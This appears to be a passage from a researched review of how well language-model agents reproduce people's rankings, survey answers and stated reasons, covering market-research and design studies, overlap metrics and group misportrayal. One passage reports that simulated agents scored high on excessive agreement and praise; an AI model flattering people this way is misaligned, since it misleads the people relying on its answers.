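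The agents look worse still against a baseline that gives every participant the same order. Compared with the standard model, the odds of ranking first were about 1.7 times as high for the individually adapted assistant, 1.6 times for the one trained on pooled ratings and 0.8 times for the one with user information in its instructions. At these odds, naming the individually adapted assistant as everyone's favourite would be right about 33% of the time, as often as the agents that held their own conversations. If the same odds also apply to the lower places, giving every participant the group's order would score a tau of about 0.22, the same as the better agents. This rough calculation suggests that most of what the agents got right was the assistants' general popularity.

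The group order can be nearly perfect while individual orders are poor because errors in different directions cancel out over many rankings. The agents that held their own conversations were strongly biased by position, ranking the assistant shown first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one shown last only 7.2% of the time. People slightly preferred the assistant shown last, ranking it best 28.6% of the time. The agents' bias cancelled out in the group order because the researchers shuffled the positions, so each assistant benefited about equally often. If they had always shown the assistants in the same order, the agents' group ranking might have just followed that order.

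The correlation of 0.99 also rests on only four assistants, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents that read the human conversations put the top two in the wrong order, while those with the slightly lower correlation of 0.98 ranked all four correctly. People's own rankings did not reliably separate the top two, so the swap would do little harm to a developer who only wanted a good assistant, but it would mislead one who wanted to know whether individual adaptation was worth its extra cost.

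Even the human order depends on how the researcher asks for it. Participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay agreed on the best assistant 72.3% of the time. Their behavior, such as which assistant they spoke to first, agreed with their stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time. An agent could therefore reproduce someone's stated ranking and still predict poorly which assistant that person would use.

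The two conditions are not equally fair tests. Agents that held their own conversations averaged 3.41 on a ten-point scale of excessive agreement and praise, while the people they played averaged 1.18. The assistants also gave these agents more opinionated answers, so the agents were ranking different material than the people had. This makes the comparison less controlled but closer to how a developer would use simulated users, since the human conversations would not exist yet. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and Kirk and colleagues describe their set-up as common but fairly naive, so agents with a newer model or a better set-up may do better.

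A language model's ranking can differ from people's even without a persona. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, studied characters built on the design of the 2023 game-town simulation. Each time a character had to plan, speak or act, GPT-4o wrote three candidate outputs and ranked them. A human annotator saw the candidates in random order and chose the best one or wrote a replacement. Two random rankings would share a first choice about 33% of the time.

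| Type of output | Top-1 match |
|---|---|
| Questions for the character to reflect on | 51.4% |
| Reflections | 47.1% |
| Actions | 39.6% |
| Dialogue | 35.3% |
| Plans | 31.2% |
| Scores for how important a memory is | 29.3% |

The annotators were eight software engineers, who judged whether an output was feasible, well timed and useful for the character's goal. They were not asked what any particular person would do, so the figures don't measure how well a model plays somebody. Only one annotator judged each step, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed. Still, on plans, Gao and colleagues would have matched the annotators about as often by choosing at random. The results are a warning to anyone who generates several plans or messages and lets the same model choose the one people will like best.

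### Fifty-seven products

Market research relies heavily on how groups rank options. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 American participants. Each survey asked 150 to 400 people how likely they were to buy one product idea, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered the same question as agents given the participants' demographic facts.

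When the researchers asked the agents for a number, nearly all of them said 3, with an occasional 2 or 4. Most people said 4 or 5. The team's solution, *semantic similarity rating*, lets the agent answer in words and works out the number afterwards:

1. The agent sees the product idea and writes a short reply, such as that it would probably buy the product because it looks easy to use.
2. A separate model turns the reply into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
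3. The same model does this for five reference statements written by the researchers, one for each point on the scale, from very unlikely to very likely to buy.
4. The researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement, which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.
5. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives a probability for each rating instead of a single number.
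6. They repeat the comparison with six sets of reference statements and average the results, then average over all the agents to get the survey's distribution and mean.

Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.66 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.50 and rescaling gives probabilities of 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, with a mean rating of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would be nearly equal, between 17% and 23%, because sentences about buying a product all resemble one another.

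Maier and colleagues judged the agents on two things. For the order of the products, they correlated the agents' mean ratings with people's across the 57 surveys, then divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human participants:

$$\text{correlation attainment} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Corr}(\text{people}, \text{agents})]}{E[\mathrm{Corr}(\text{people}, \text{other people})]}$$

The score for the distribution within each survey is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the share answering 1, the share answering 1 or 2, and so on). A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The table also includes a method in which the agent writes a reply and the same model, acting as a rating expert, turns it into a number.

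| Agents and method | Correlation attainment | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | about 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, reply rated by the model | 85% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini, direct number | about 80% | 0.39 |
| Gemini, reply rated by the model | 90% | 0.59 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity | about 90% | 0.80 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity, no demographic facts | 50% | 0.91 |

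The agents that rated nearly everything 3 still ordered the products fairly well, because their rare 2s and 4s went to the right products. The agents without demographic facts had the most realistic distribution in the table and the same average as people, 4.0, but they rated almost everything highly, which lost much of the order. A company that checked only the distribution would have picked these agents, even though they were the worst for choosing a product.

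The agents also used more information than the broad type of product and customer. A conventional machine-learning model trained on people's answers to half the surveys reached a correlation attainment of 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for semantic similarity rating in the same test.

The 90% is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys. The results therefore do not show how well the method works on products it was not adjusted for. When the researchers wrote new statements for a different question, about how relevant the idea was, semantic similarity rating reached 82% with Gemini, while having the model rate its own replies reached 91%.

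Like retest agreement, the denominator of correlation attainment is not a true ceiling, and for much the same reason. Both halves of the human sample contain random noise that a perfect predictor would not have. If the halves correlate at 0.80, a perfect predictor would correlate with either half at $\sqrt{0.80}$, or about 0.89, and its correlation attainment would be 112%. A score of 90% would then be about four-fifths of the best possible.

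The scoring method also creates part of the realistic spread. Even if every agent wrote the same sentence, the method would divide it among several ratings and produce a plausible-looking distribution. The similarity of 0.88 therefore cannot show that the agents differed from one another as people do.

These faults may not matter much for screening ideas. The people's averages varied little across products, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The agents' averages were much more spread out because the agents marked unattractive products down harder. Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since it makes weak ideas easier to spot. But a high correlation can come mainly from recognising the weak ideas, and a company about to launch a single product would also want to know how often the agents' favourite was among people's top few. The company also couldn't decide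 from a ranking alone whether to launch anything, because even the top-ranked product may be unpopular.

### Twenty older adults and eight scenarios

Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, then used their agents for a policy question, which makes the gap between order and amount more important. They asked 20 people in China aged 60 or over whether they would use a paid digital care service with health monitoring and fall alerts. Each person answered for eight versions of a neighbourhood, which varied in whether the neighbours were close or hardly knew each other, whether a trusted health centre recommended the service or an unknown company offered it, and whether there was a tradition of mutual help. Twenty agents with a similar mix of income, education and occupation read the same scenarios.

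Across the eight scenarios, the share of agents willing to use the service correlated at 0.974 with the share of people willing to use it. Trust mattered most to both agents and people, followed by mutual help and then close ties. The agents were more extreme than the people, with more of them willing in favourable scenarios and fewer in unfavourable ones.

A correlation this high is unlikely to be an accident, even with only eight averages, but the task was easy. Nearly anyone would guess that a trusted recommendation and helpful neighbours make people more willing, and a rule that added up the favourable features would probably correlate well with the human answers too. The study also cannot test whether any agent ordered the scenarios as a particular person did, because the agents were not copies of the 20 participants.

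The agents reproduced the differences between social groups less well. Ling and colleagues counted how often a change from low to high trust turned a refusal into acceptance. Among those with low socioeconomic status, this happened for 33.3% of people but 16.7% of agents. Among those with high status, it happened for 66.7% of people and 83.3% of agents. The researchers suggest that agents may react more strongly than people to social inequality, but each group had only about six people, so each gap between people and agents amounts to one person.

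They then ran a larger simulation with 200 agents and raised the initial trust of the low-status ones by one point on a scale that ends at 5. Adoption of the service among all agents rose from 73.2% to 84.5%. That forecast depends on how strongly poorer people respond to trust, and the human data on this come from six people. The correlation of 0.974 supports the claim that more trust would increase adoption, but it doesn't show by how much.

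### When the order is right and the numbers are wrong

The poor showing of digital twins in Pew's September 2026 test, which Smith describes, seems to contradict these results. But a pollster publishes percentages, so Pew was testing the levels of the answers, and a correlation does not depend on levels at all. For any constant $a$ and any positive $b$,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(Y,\; a + bY) = 1$$

Suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of people support three policies, and the agents' figures are 70%, 85% and 100%. The correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1, but every figure is at least 30 points too high, the differences between policies are 1.5 times as large as the real ones, and the most popular policy appears to have no opponents. Pew found that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal, which is an error of this kind because their most popular answer can still be the most popular one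 among people.

Errors within subgroups are more dangerous for people who only want to know the order of the options. In this invented example, half the customers are younger and half are older, and the figures are the percentages who like each of two advertisements.

| | Younger, ad X | Younger, ad Y | Older, ad X | Older, ad Y | Everyone, ad X | Everyone, ad Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
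| Agents | 45 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The agents' overall figures are exactly right, but the agents reverse the preferences of both age groups. A company that used them to pick one advertisement for everyone would choose well, but if it used them to target each age group, it would send both groups the advertisement they like less.

In practice, subgroup errors can be large even when the totals are close. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, which summarises the firm's earlier tests, reports that synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the real totals on political questions that pollsters ask often. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and could reach 30 in the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but Pew Research Center describes a similar pattern across other studies, in which AI estimates stereotype groups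 and represent Republicans less well than Democrats.

How much this harms an order depends on the kind of error. If agents only exaggerate a real difference between two groups, as Pew found they tend to, they will still rank the group that supports a policy more above the other. If they are accurate about Democrats but wrong about Republicans, they can put the two groups in the wrong order, or order the options correctly for Democrats but incorrectly for Republicans.

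Adding more agents does not solve the problem. In one test in Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also published by Verasight, going from 500 agents to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Averaging worked in the experiment with the four assistants because the agents erred in different directions. When most agents playing Republicans make the same mistake, it remains in the average. Anyone who plans to treat groups differently therefore needs to compare the agents' order with real people's answers within each group, using enough people per group to tell a real reversal from chance.

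## The view that the agent should give the person's reasons

A good prediction of people's choices can be enough for somebody who only has to prepare for what they will do, but somebody who wants to change what they do also needs to know why they do it. For example, suppose two teenagers each have a bad day and post nothing about it. One writes a few lines, worries about who will see them and deletes the draft. The other never considers posting. An agent that posts nothing matches what both teenagers did. Yet a social media company could help the first by letting her choose who sees a post, while this would make no difference to the second.

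*What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) also gives an example from public health, in which two pregnant women miss an automated call about their health. One shares a phone with her household, and the other distrusts the caller. A health service would need to find another way to reach the first woman and to build trust with the second. An agent that misses the call would be scored as correct for either woman, but that result wouldn't show the service which approach to take.

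On this view, a simulation used to explain or change behaviour must reproduce people's reasons as well as their choices. Kim and Boggust accept that matching behaviour is enough for pure prediction. A city that only needs to know how many riders will pay a higher fare can therefore ignore their reasons. But if the city wants fewer objections, it has to know whether the objectors can't afford the fare or think the service isn't worth it.

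Defenders of the match rate could correctly answer that enough varied choices would separate the two teenagers. If the company let them both limit their audience, the first might post and the second still wouldn't. But that would mean running the experiment on real teenagers, and the company wanted a simulation because it hadn't built the feature yet.

### Keeping the reasoning with the action

People can behave the same way for different reasons. One citizen may consider joining a protest but stay home for fear of trouble at work, while another stays home because they never thought of going. A junior employee may endorse a plan because disagreeing feels dangerous, while a senior colleague endorses it because they find it convincing. The same reason can also lead to opposite actions, since worries about privacy make some teenagers overshare and others withdraw. A platform's posting rate can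 stay level for years while the people who post, and their reasons for posting, change.

A simulation meets Kim and Boggust's standard of *representational adequacy* if the reasoning an agent states matches what members of the simulated population would say in that situation. To check this, a researcher has to keep a scenario–reasoning–action triple for every answer, whereas most tests of agents keep the action and discard the reasoning. In their example, a teenager considers posting about a bad day where friends, acquaintances and a few adults can see it (the scenario). Two of the friends might pass on a screenshot, and a vulnerable post invites judgment, which outweighs the wish to share (the reasoning). The teenager deletes the draft (the action).

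Whether a simulation is adequate always depends on the claim it has to support. The same simulated teenagers might be good enough for studying whether fear of screenshots keeps people quiet, but useless for studying addiction to the platform. The standard is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because an agent only needs to preserve the distinctions that the claim depends on. However, researchers could cheat by deciding which distinctions matter after seeing which ones the agents got right. They could prevent this by stating the claim beforehand, as Kim and Boggust recommend, and also writing down the distinctions it depends on.

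A person's reasons are harder to establish than their recorded choices. People have only partial access to their own reasoning and may offer the reasons that sound best. Experts and earlier research can help check what they say, but a researcher who accepted only reasons already in the literature could never discover a new one. Kim and Boggust therefore want researchers to combine people's own accounts with expert judgment and earlier research. They also want a simulation to give the right reasons to the right people, because it can produce the correct number of frightened, silent teenagers and still attribute the fear to the wrong ones. Their paper argues for this approach but reports no experiment, and it leaves open how to measure adequacy.

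One objection is that people often make up their reasons after choosing, so an agent that does the same is only behaving like a person. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, reply that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about cause and effect, whereas a model's justification may draw on none of these. Comparing the agent's stated reasons with the person's cannot show whether those reasons drive either one's choices, but the comparison is still worth making. A company that interviewed its customers would have only their stated reasons to work with, so an agent that replaces those interviews should at least state the same ones.

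Few datasets record what a person saw, what they did and why. *OPeRA* (2025) comes close for online shopping. It records what 51 shoppers saw and did and, for 604 of their 28,904 actions, the reason they gave at the time. Its tests score models only on predicting the shopper's next action, not the reason. GPT-4.1, the best of four models, predicted the exact action about 22% of the time. Letting the models read the shopper's earlier reasons changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and slightly lowered it for two of the four. Because the dataset has so few reasons, this is weak evidence about whether reasons help models predict actions.

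### Counting shared reasons

Free-text reasons need more work than ticked boxes before anyone can compare them. A careful comparison goes roughly as follows.

1. People make their choice and then explain it in their own words. The agents do the same in the same order. The order matters because, in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices.
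2. The researcher reads the human explanations and lists the reasons that recur. This list is the *codebook*. Each entry needs a definition and a direction, because "the price" can be a reason to buy or a reason not to.
3. The researcher mixes the human and agent explanations and removes anything that identifies the source. Coders then mark which reasons each text contains. They also need a code for reasons outside the list, or whatever the agents invent will simply vanish from the count.
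4. A second coder marks a sample independently, and the researcher calculates Cohen's kappa between the two.
5. The researcher compares each person's set of reasons with the agent's.

If $H$ is the person's set of reasons and $A$ the agent's, the *Jaccard overlap* is the number of reasons they share divided by the number of different reasons that either of them gave:

$$J = \frac{|H \cap A|}{|H \cup A|}$$

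Two further figures show what kind of mistake the agent makes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap A|}{|H|}$$

Precision is the share of the agent's reasons that the person also gave, and recall is the share of the person's reasons that the agent found. An agent that lists every reason it can think of will have high recall and low precision.

Jaccard overlap leaves out reasons that neither side mentioned, and it should. *HEART* (2026) coded the explanations that people and language models gave when judging which of two replies offered better emotional support. Where both preferred the same reply, they either both mentioned or both omitted a theme in 68% of cases. That figure includes shared omissions, which can increase just because the codebook is longer. Suppose a person and an agent give three reasons each and have one in common. With a codebook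 of ten reasons, they agree on six (one that both gave and five that neither did), or 60%. With a codebook of twenty, they agree on 80%. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.20 in both cases.

Two trained people can agree fairly well when they sort explanations by type of reasoning. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they used eight types and got kappas of 0.83 and 0.79 on two datasets. Using a language model as the coder is cheaper, but models can score the same text very differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored a business discussion of tariffs for political risk. OpenAI's model gave it 0.75 and Qwen gave it 0.00, although both cited the same passages, because the models differed in what they counted as political risk. A model coder therefore needs the same written definitions as a human one, and people should code a sample to check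 it.

### Two guests and one agent

At the party, P1 and P1's agent both join the conversation. Between them they give five reasons for joining, but they share only one, that confronting the man could make him violent. P1 also says that the woman looked frightened and "I know her". The agent also says that joining in keeps the evening friendly and includes everyone.

P2 also joined the conversation and gave two reasons: confronting the man could make him violent, and joining in keeps the evening friendly. P1's agent gave both reasons.

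| Comparison | Reasons shared | Different reasons in all | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1's agent and P1 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| P1's agent and P2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| P1 and P2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

P1's agent has a precision and recall of one third against P1. Against P2, whom it was not meant to play, its precision is two thirds and its recall is 1. P2's reasons also overlap with P1's slightly more than the agent's do, although P2 knows nothing about P1's reasons. The agent is still a success by match rate. A host who relied on the agent would learn that guests step in to keep things pleasant, and would miss that P1 stepped in for a frightened friend and might have left a stranger alone.

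The breadth of the codes affects the result, much as merging options affects a match rate. If a coder files "she looked frightened" and "he could become violent" under "safety", and the friendly evening and including everyone under "atmosphere", P1's reasons become safety and knowing her, and the agent's become safety and atmosphere. Their overlap rises from 0.20 to 0.33, but the broader codes hide the difference between fear for the woman and fear of the man's reaction. They also make the agent's overlap with P2 equal to 1, so a researcher who also calculates the wrong-person overlap will see that the improvement isn't real.

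### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.20 means little until the researcher knows how much would arise without any knowledge of the person. People in the same situation tend to mention the same few things, and people who make the same choice even more so. A *shuffled control* measures this by comparing each agent with people it doesn't play. If the control includes people who chose differently, an agent can beat it merely by getting the choice right, so the fairest version uses only people who chose the same option:

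$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(H_i, A_i) - \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} J(H_j, A_i)\right]$$

$S_i$ is the set of other people who made the same choice as person $i$, and anyone whose choice was unique must be left out. A positive $\Delta$ means that agents tend to give the reasons of the person they play more than those of others who made the same choice. With only P2 for comparison, P1's agent scores $0.20 - 0.67 = -0.47$, but one pair of guests is too few to draw conclusions about agents in general.

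The overlap between the reasons of two people who made the same choice is another useful reference, and it can be surprisingly low. Some of the best data comes from work on *human label variation*, which studies why people label the same text differently. In the task used here, people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *LiTEx* (2025) defined eight categories for their explanations, such as relying on background knowledge or pointing out that the text doesn't mention something. Hong and colleagues applied these categories to two datasets in which four people had labelled the same items. When all four chose the same label, pairs of explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other.

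Those figures probably overstate how well people do, since eight broad types of reasoning are easier to match than specific reasons for stepping in at a party. One annotator relied on background knowledge for 54% of explanations, while two others did so for 20% and 16% on the same items. An agent would have to pick up individual differences like these to beat the control, and a persona made of demographic facts is unlikely to contain them.

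People don't always repeat their own reasons either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge the same statements first against a text and then against an image. Among 850 pairs of explanations, the annotator kept both the label and the reason in 234 and changed only the reason in 157. So when the label stayed the same and the coder could tell whether the reason had changed, it had changed about 40% of the time. This rate doesn't measure forgetfulness, because the study used items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted, and an image offers different evidence from a text. But it suggests that researchers should ask some participants to explain their choices twice, as with retest agreement for choices, before counting every missing reason as the agent's error.

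Researchers can avoid coding by asking people to rate a list of reasons. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning and asked how new facts would change their opinions. For instance, they asked people how they would feel about the cameras, and how much privacy or freedom would matter to them, if footage were kept for only two days. GPT-4o then predicted the answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

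| What GPT-4o read | Predictions counted as correct |
|---|---|
| The person's own answers | 63.1% |
| Another person's answers on the same topic | 39.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 39.8% |

Another person's answers helped the model no more than demographic facts did, so the model was drawing on what the individual had said. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 58.2%, and the 13 people whose second session the researchers used matched their own earlier answers within the same margins 85.7% of the time. The score also combines opinions with the weights people gave to reasons, so it doesn't show how well the model predicted the reasons alone. A ready-made list can also suggest reasons people didn't have, which free text avoids. For example, P1 might rate "it includes everyone" as fairly important without having thought of it before.

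### Why similar text is a poor substitute

Many researchers skip the codebook and use software to measure how similar two explanations are. The simplest method counts shared words, but it misses similar reasons that are worded differently. "She looked frightened" and "he was scaring her", for example, give a similar reason but share no words. Embeddings, which compare texts by meaning, handle this better. However, two explanations of the same choice can score as similar even when their reasons differ, because both are about the same subject.

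Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show the problem with a little algebra. Imagine that an embedding has one part $c$ for what the researcher wants to measure, here the reason, and a separate part $z$ for topic, style and length. The cosine similarity of texts 1 and 2 is then

$$\cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{c_1 \cdot c_2 + z_1 \cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\|c_1\|^2 + \|z_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_2\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2}}$$

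Suppose the topic part is the same in both texts and three times as long as the reason part. Two explanations then score 1 if their reasons are identical, $9/10 = 0.90$ if the reasons are unrelated, and still $(9-1)/10 = 0.80$ if the reasons are exact opposites. Real embeddings don't divide cleanly into a topic part and a reason part, so it is even harder to remove the topic from the score.

Cosine similarity scores can miss negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about funding that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was turned into its opposite. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such results to these scores depending mainly on topic. This is a serious fault for comparing rationales, because "I trust the dermatologist's tests" and "I don't trust the dermatologist's tests" lead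 to opposite decisions.

Hong and colleagues used both kinds of measure on the same explanations. The share of explanations in the same category fell from 76% on items where all four people agreed to 50% on items that drew three different labels in one dataset, and from 62% to 54% in the other. Average cosine similarity also fell, but by fewer points, from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.58 to 0.54. The two measures have different scales, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable. Similarity may be enough to detect a change across thousands of texts, but it can't be used to identify which objection a company's customers have.

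### Sunscreen and borrowed selling points

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested whether simulated reasons can substitute for real ones. They showed 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 three invented sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one with botanical ingredients for 499 rupees, one formulated by a dermatologist for 699, and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each product from 1 to 5 and explained why, which gave 282 ratings with explanations.

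The researchers drew up seven families of reasons from the explanations: price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients, premium or Korean appeal, fit with Indian skin and climate, feel in daily use, and safety. Each reason was scored +1 if it counted in favour of buying, −1 if against and 0 if absent. Language models coded the explanations without access to the ratings. The researchers instructed them not to credit a woman with a reason just because the product description mentioned it.

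Pandey and Jajoo then trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to predict each woman's rating. One version used her background, her sunscreen habits and the product's features, and its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding her coded reasons cut the error to 0.625. In a version that also used how believable she found the sunscreen and how different from other products it seemed to her, adding the reasons cut the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

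This shows that the codes contain information about the decision, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The women wrote their explanations after giving the rating, and someone who has just ticked "definitely would not buy" will mostly write down objections. The codes' signs alone would therefore reveal much of the rating, even if the coder had confused price with safety. Pandey and Jajoo removed codes that plainly restated the intention to buy, but they couldn't remove this effect, and they don't claim that the reasons caused the ratings.

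To test the agents, the researchers gave a model from the GPT-5 family the same background, habits and product features, along with the codebook, and had it predict which reasons each woman would give. They then replaced the real reasons in the regression with these simulated ones. They did this for 30 difficult cases and added two controls. The first set every reason to zero. The second gave each woman somebody else's real reasons, so that each reason was as common as before but belonged to the wrong person or product.

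| Reasons given to the regression | Average error, 30 difficult cases |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Real reasons from a mismatched case | 1.853 |
| Simulated | 2.276 |

Predictions made with the simulated reasons were worse than those made with no reasons. They were even worse than guessing 3 for every woman, which can never be off by more than two points. The Jaccard overlap between the simulated and real reasons was 0.203, and the model did not name exactly the right set in any of the 30 cases. Recall was 0.625 but precision was only 0.210, which implies that the model listed roughly three reasons for every one that a woman gave.

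In one case, a woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, so her answer was coded −1 for natural ingredients and −1 for trust in the evidence. A simulated answer may count natural ingredients and local fit in the product's favour, because the product description presents them that way. Pandey and Jajoo call this *concept echoing*. Without signs on the codes, the two answers would share one reason out of three, an overlap of 0.33, but with signs they share none. A company that followed the simulated answer would advertise the plant-based ingredients more heavily to a customer who had rejected the product because of them.

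The simulated reasons may have made the predictions worse partly because of how the test was set up. The regression was trained on women who gave few reasons, so a list three times as long could make its predictions too extreme even if it included the right reasons. Shuffling the simulated reasons among the women would have helped to check this. If the shuffled reasons did equally badly, the problem would be what simulated reasons look like in general. The cases were also deliberately hard, and the model had read nothing the woman wrote, so an agent built from a long interview might do better.

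In a richer set-up, Google's Gemma model read a woman's comments on the other two sunscreens and wrote answers about the third in the voice of a sceptic, a balanced customer and an enthusiast. The predictions improved a lot when the researchers used the real rating to pick the best voice for each case, but an algorithm that picked without seeing the rating did hardly better than averaging all the voices. Pandey and Jajoo conclude that the pool contains useful answers and that the difficulty is choosing among them. That is plausible, but picking from several different guesses after seeing the answer would make anyone look good, so the first result is little evidence of what the model understood.

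### Twenty-nine design tests

The sunscreen study had one product category and fewer than a hundred people. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) is broader. It reuses 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online platform for design research. Across 78 tasks, 2,073 participants chose between designs such as app screens, notifications, illustrations or pieces of text. Many also answered open questions about their choice, ranging from "why?" to what the chosen option made them think. All three researchers work at UXtweak, which has an interest in showing that designers still need real participants.

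GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions. In the main version, the persona described the whole audience, and the model wrote answers for 20 participants at a time. Other versions used one persona per participant, removed the details from the persona, reduced the randomness of the output or switched to the newer GPT-5.2. The agents' most popular design was also the most popular among people in 53% of tasks, or 65% with GPT-5.2. Guessing between the two designs would be right half the time.

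Kuric and colleagues compared the explanations by averaging all the human answers to a question, averaging all the simulated ones and measuring how similar the two averages were. The similarity was about 0.25 for words and about 0.70 for meaning. Between the main simulation and its variants, which changed the model or the persona, it was about 0.4 for words and 0.9 for meaning. The main simulation's explanations were therefore much closer to those of its variants than to people's.

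The 0.70 is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how similar one half of the participants was to the other half. With about 70 people per test on average, that similarity might also be well below 1. The score compares averages, so it can't show whether an agent gave the reasons of the person it played. Embedding similarity can also be high partly because everyone was discussing the same designs.

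Kuric and colleagues found that the agents' explanations differed from people's whether or not the two groups preferred the same design. People tended to mention a specific difference between the options, such as a button being on the left instead of the right, or how a design made them feel. Agents cited general virtues such as clarity, or praised the visibility of a button that was identical in every option. Some praised a purely decorative picture as useful for a task the model had made up.

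The agents never said that they disliked all the options, and they didn't object to an unfamiliar word or to a screen that asked for personal information. Designers run such tests largely to hear complaints of this kind. Measuring the variety of the answers wouldn't have revealed that these complaints were missing, because in the main version the agents' explanations were about as varied as people's. Agents with individual personas did worse, giving longer, more repetitive answers that were the least like people's. The researchers based these findings on their own reading and not on a count of coded reasons, so the findings show what kinds of error occur better than how often they occur.

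Agents in other settings also tend to give general reasons. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design agents to express their preferences on matters such as restrictions on charging vehicles. Opponents of the restrictions worried that they might need a vehicle urgently and find it unavailable. Where the agents lacked such details, they appealed to the person's "core values" or to principles such as choice and transparency. Someone coding the answers generously might label both "freedom", but only the person's answer points to a remedy, which is to keep enough charge in reserve for an emergency.

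Reasons are still relevant to predicting choices. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) built digital twins from interviews and had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how closely each twin's reasoning matched the person's. Twins with closer reasoning also predicted ratings and rankings more accurately. The embedding similarity of the two explanations, which is supposed to measure much the same thing, unexpectedly behaved differently. People explained their reactions by what they saw or heard in the material, whereas twins more often brought up personal circumstances from the interview. So a long persona can lead an agent to cite facts that are true of the person but absent from the person's own explanation.

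## The view that the people simulated should judge the agent

For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Michael Fell had a language model write a description of each participant, which that person's agent then used to answer questions about household energy. One participant objected to the phrase "in mid-life", and Fell then checked the other descriptions for similar wording. No score would have led him to check them. The phrase was irrelevant to anyone's electricity tariff, so it would hardly have changed a choice or a ranking, and nobody writing a codebook of reasons for energy decisions would have included it.

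According to the fourth view, the people an agent plays should read its answers and say what is wrong with them. One reason is that scores reveal only the faults a researcher thought to measure, whereas a reader can object to anything. Another is fairness. When a company or a ministry presents a model's words as the views of a group, members of that group have a claim to say whether the portrayal is right, even if the agent scores well. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish the corresponding risks in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*. A study is invalid if the simulated answers fail to capture what it set out to examine, and it involves *epistemic injustice* if the model systematically misrepresents certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge.

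A person's verdict is useful evidence only if people can recognise a good simulation of themselves, and they may prefer a flattering one. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) warns that a clone can cause discomfort when it contradicts someone's idea of themselves, which could happen whether the clone is right or wrong. People have a claim to be heard even if they judge accuracy poorly, since someone can reasonably object to an accurate description that degrades them. So a person's complaint or approval doesn't prove whether the agent is accurate.

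### Imitating a group from outside

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, give a reason to expect models to portray people in ways those people would reject. Online text rarely identifies its author. When a text mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted, so a model told to speak as a blind person may produce what sighted people imagine blind people think. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and gave its opinion on immigration, it brought up being unable to see the crowds at the border.

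To test this, the researchers had people from 16 American groups answer open questions as themselves, and had outsiders answer as they imagined a member of the group would. About 3,200 people took part. Four models then gave 100 answers to each question for each group, and software measured whether these were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. With six measures and four models, each question produced 24 comparisons. The table shows how many of these found the model significantly closer to the outsiders.

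| Group the model played | What life is like in America (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | under half | 27 |
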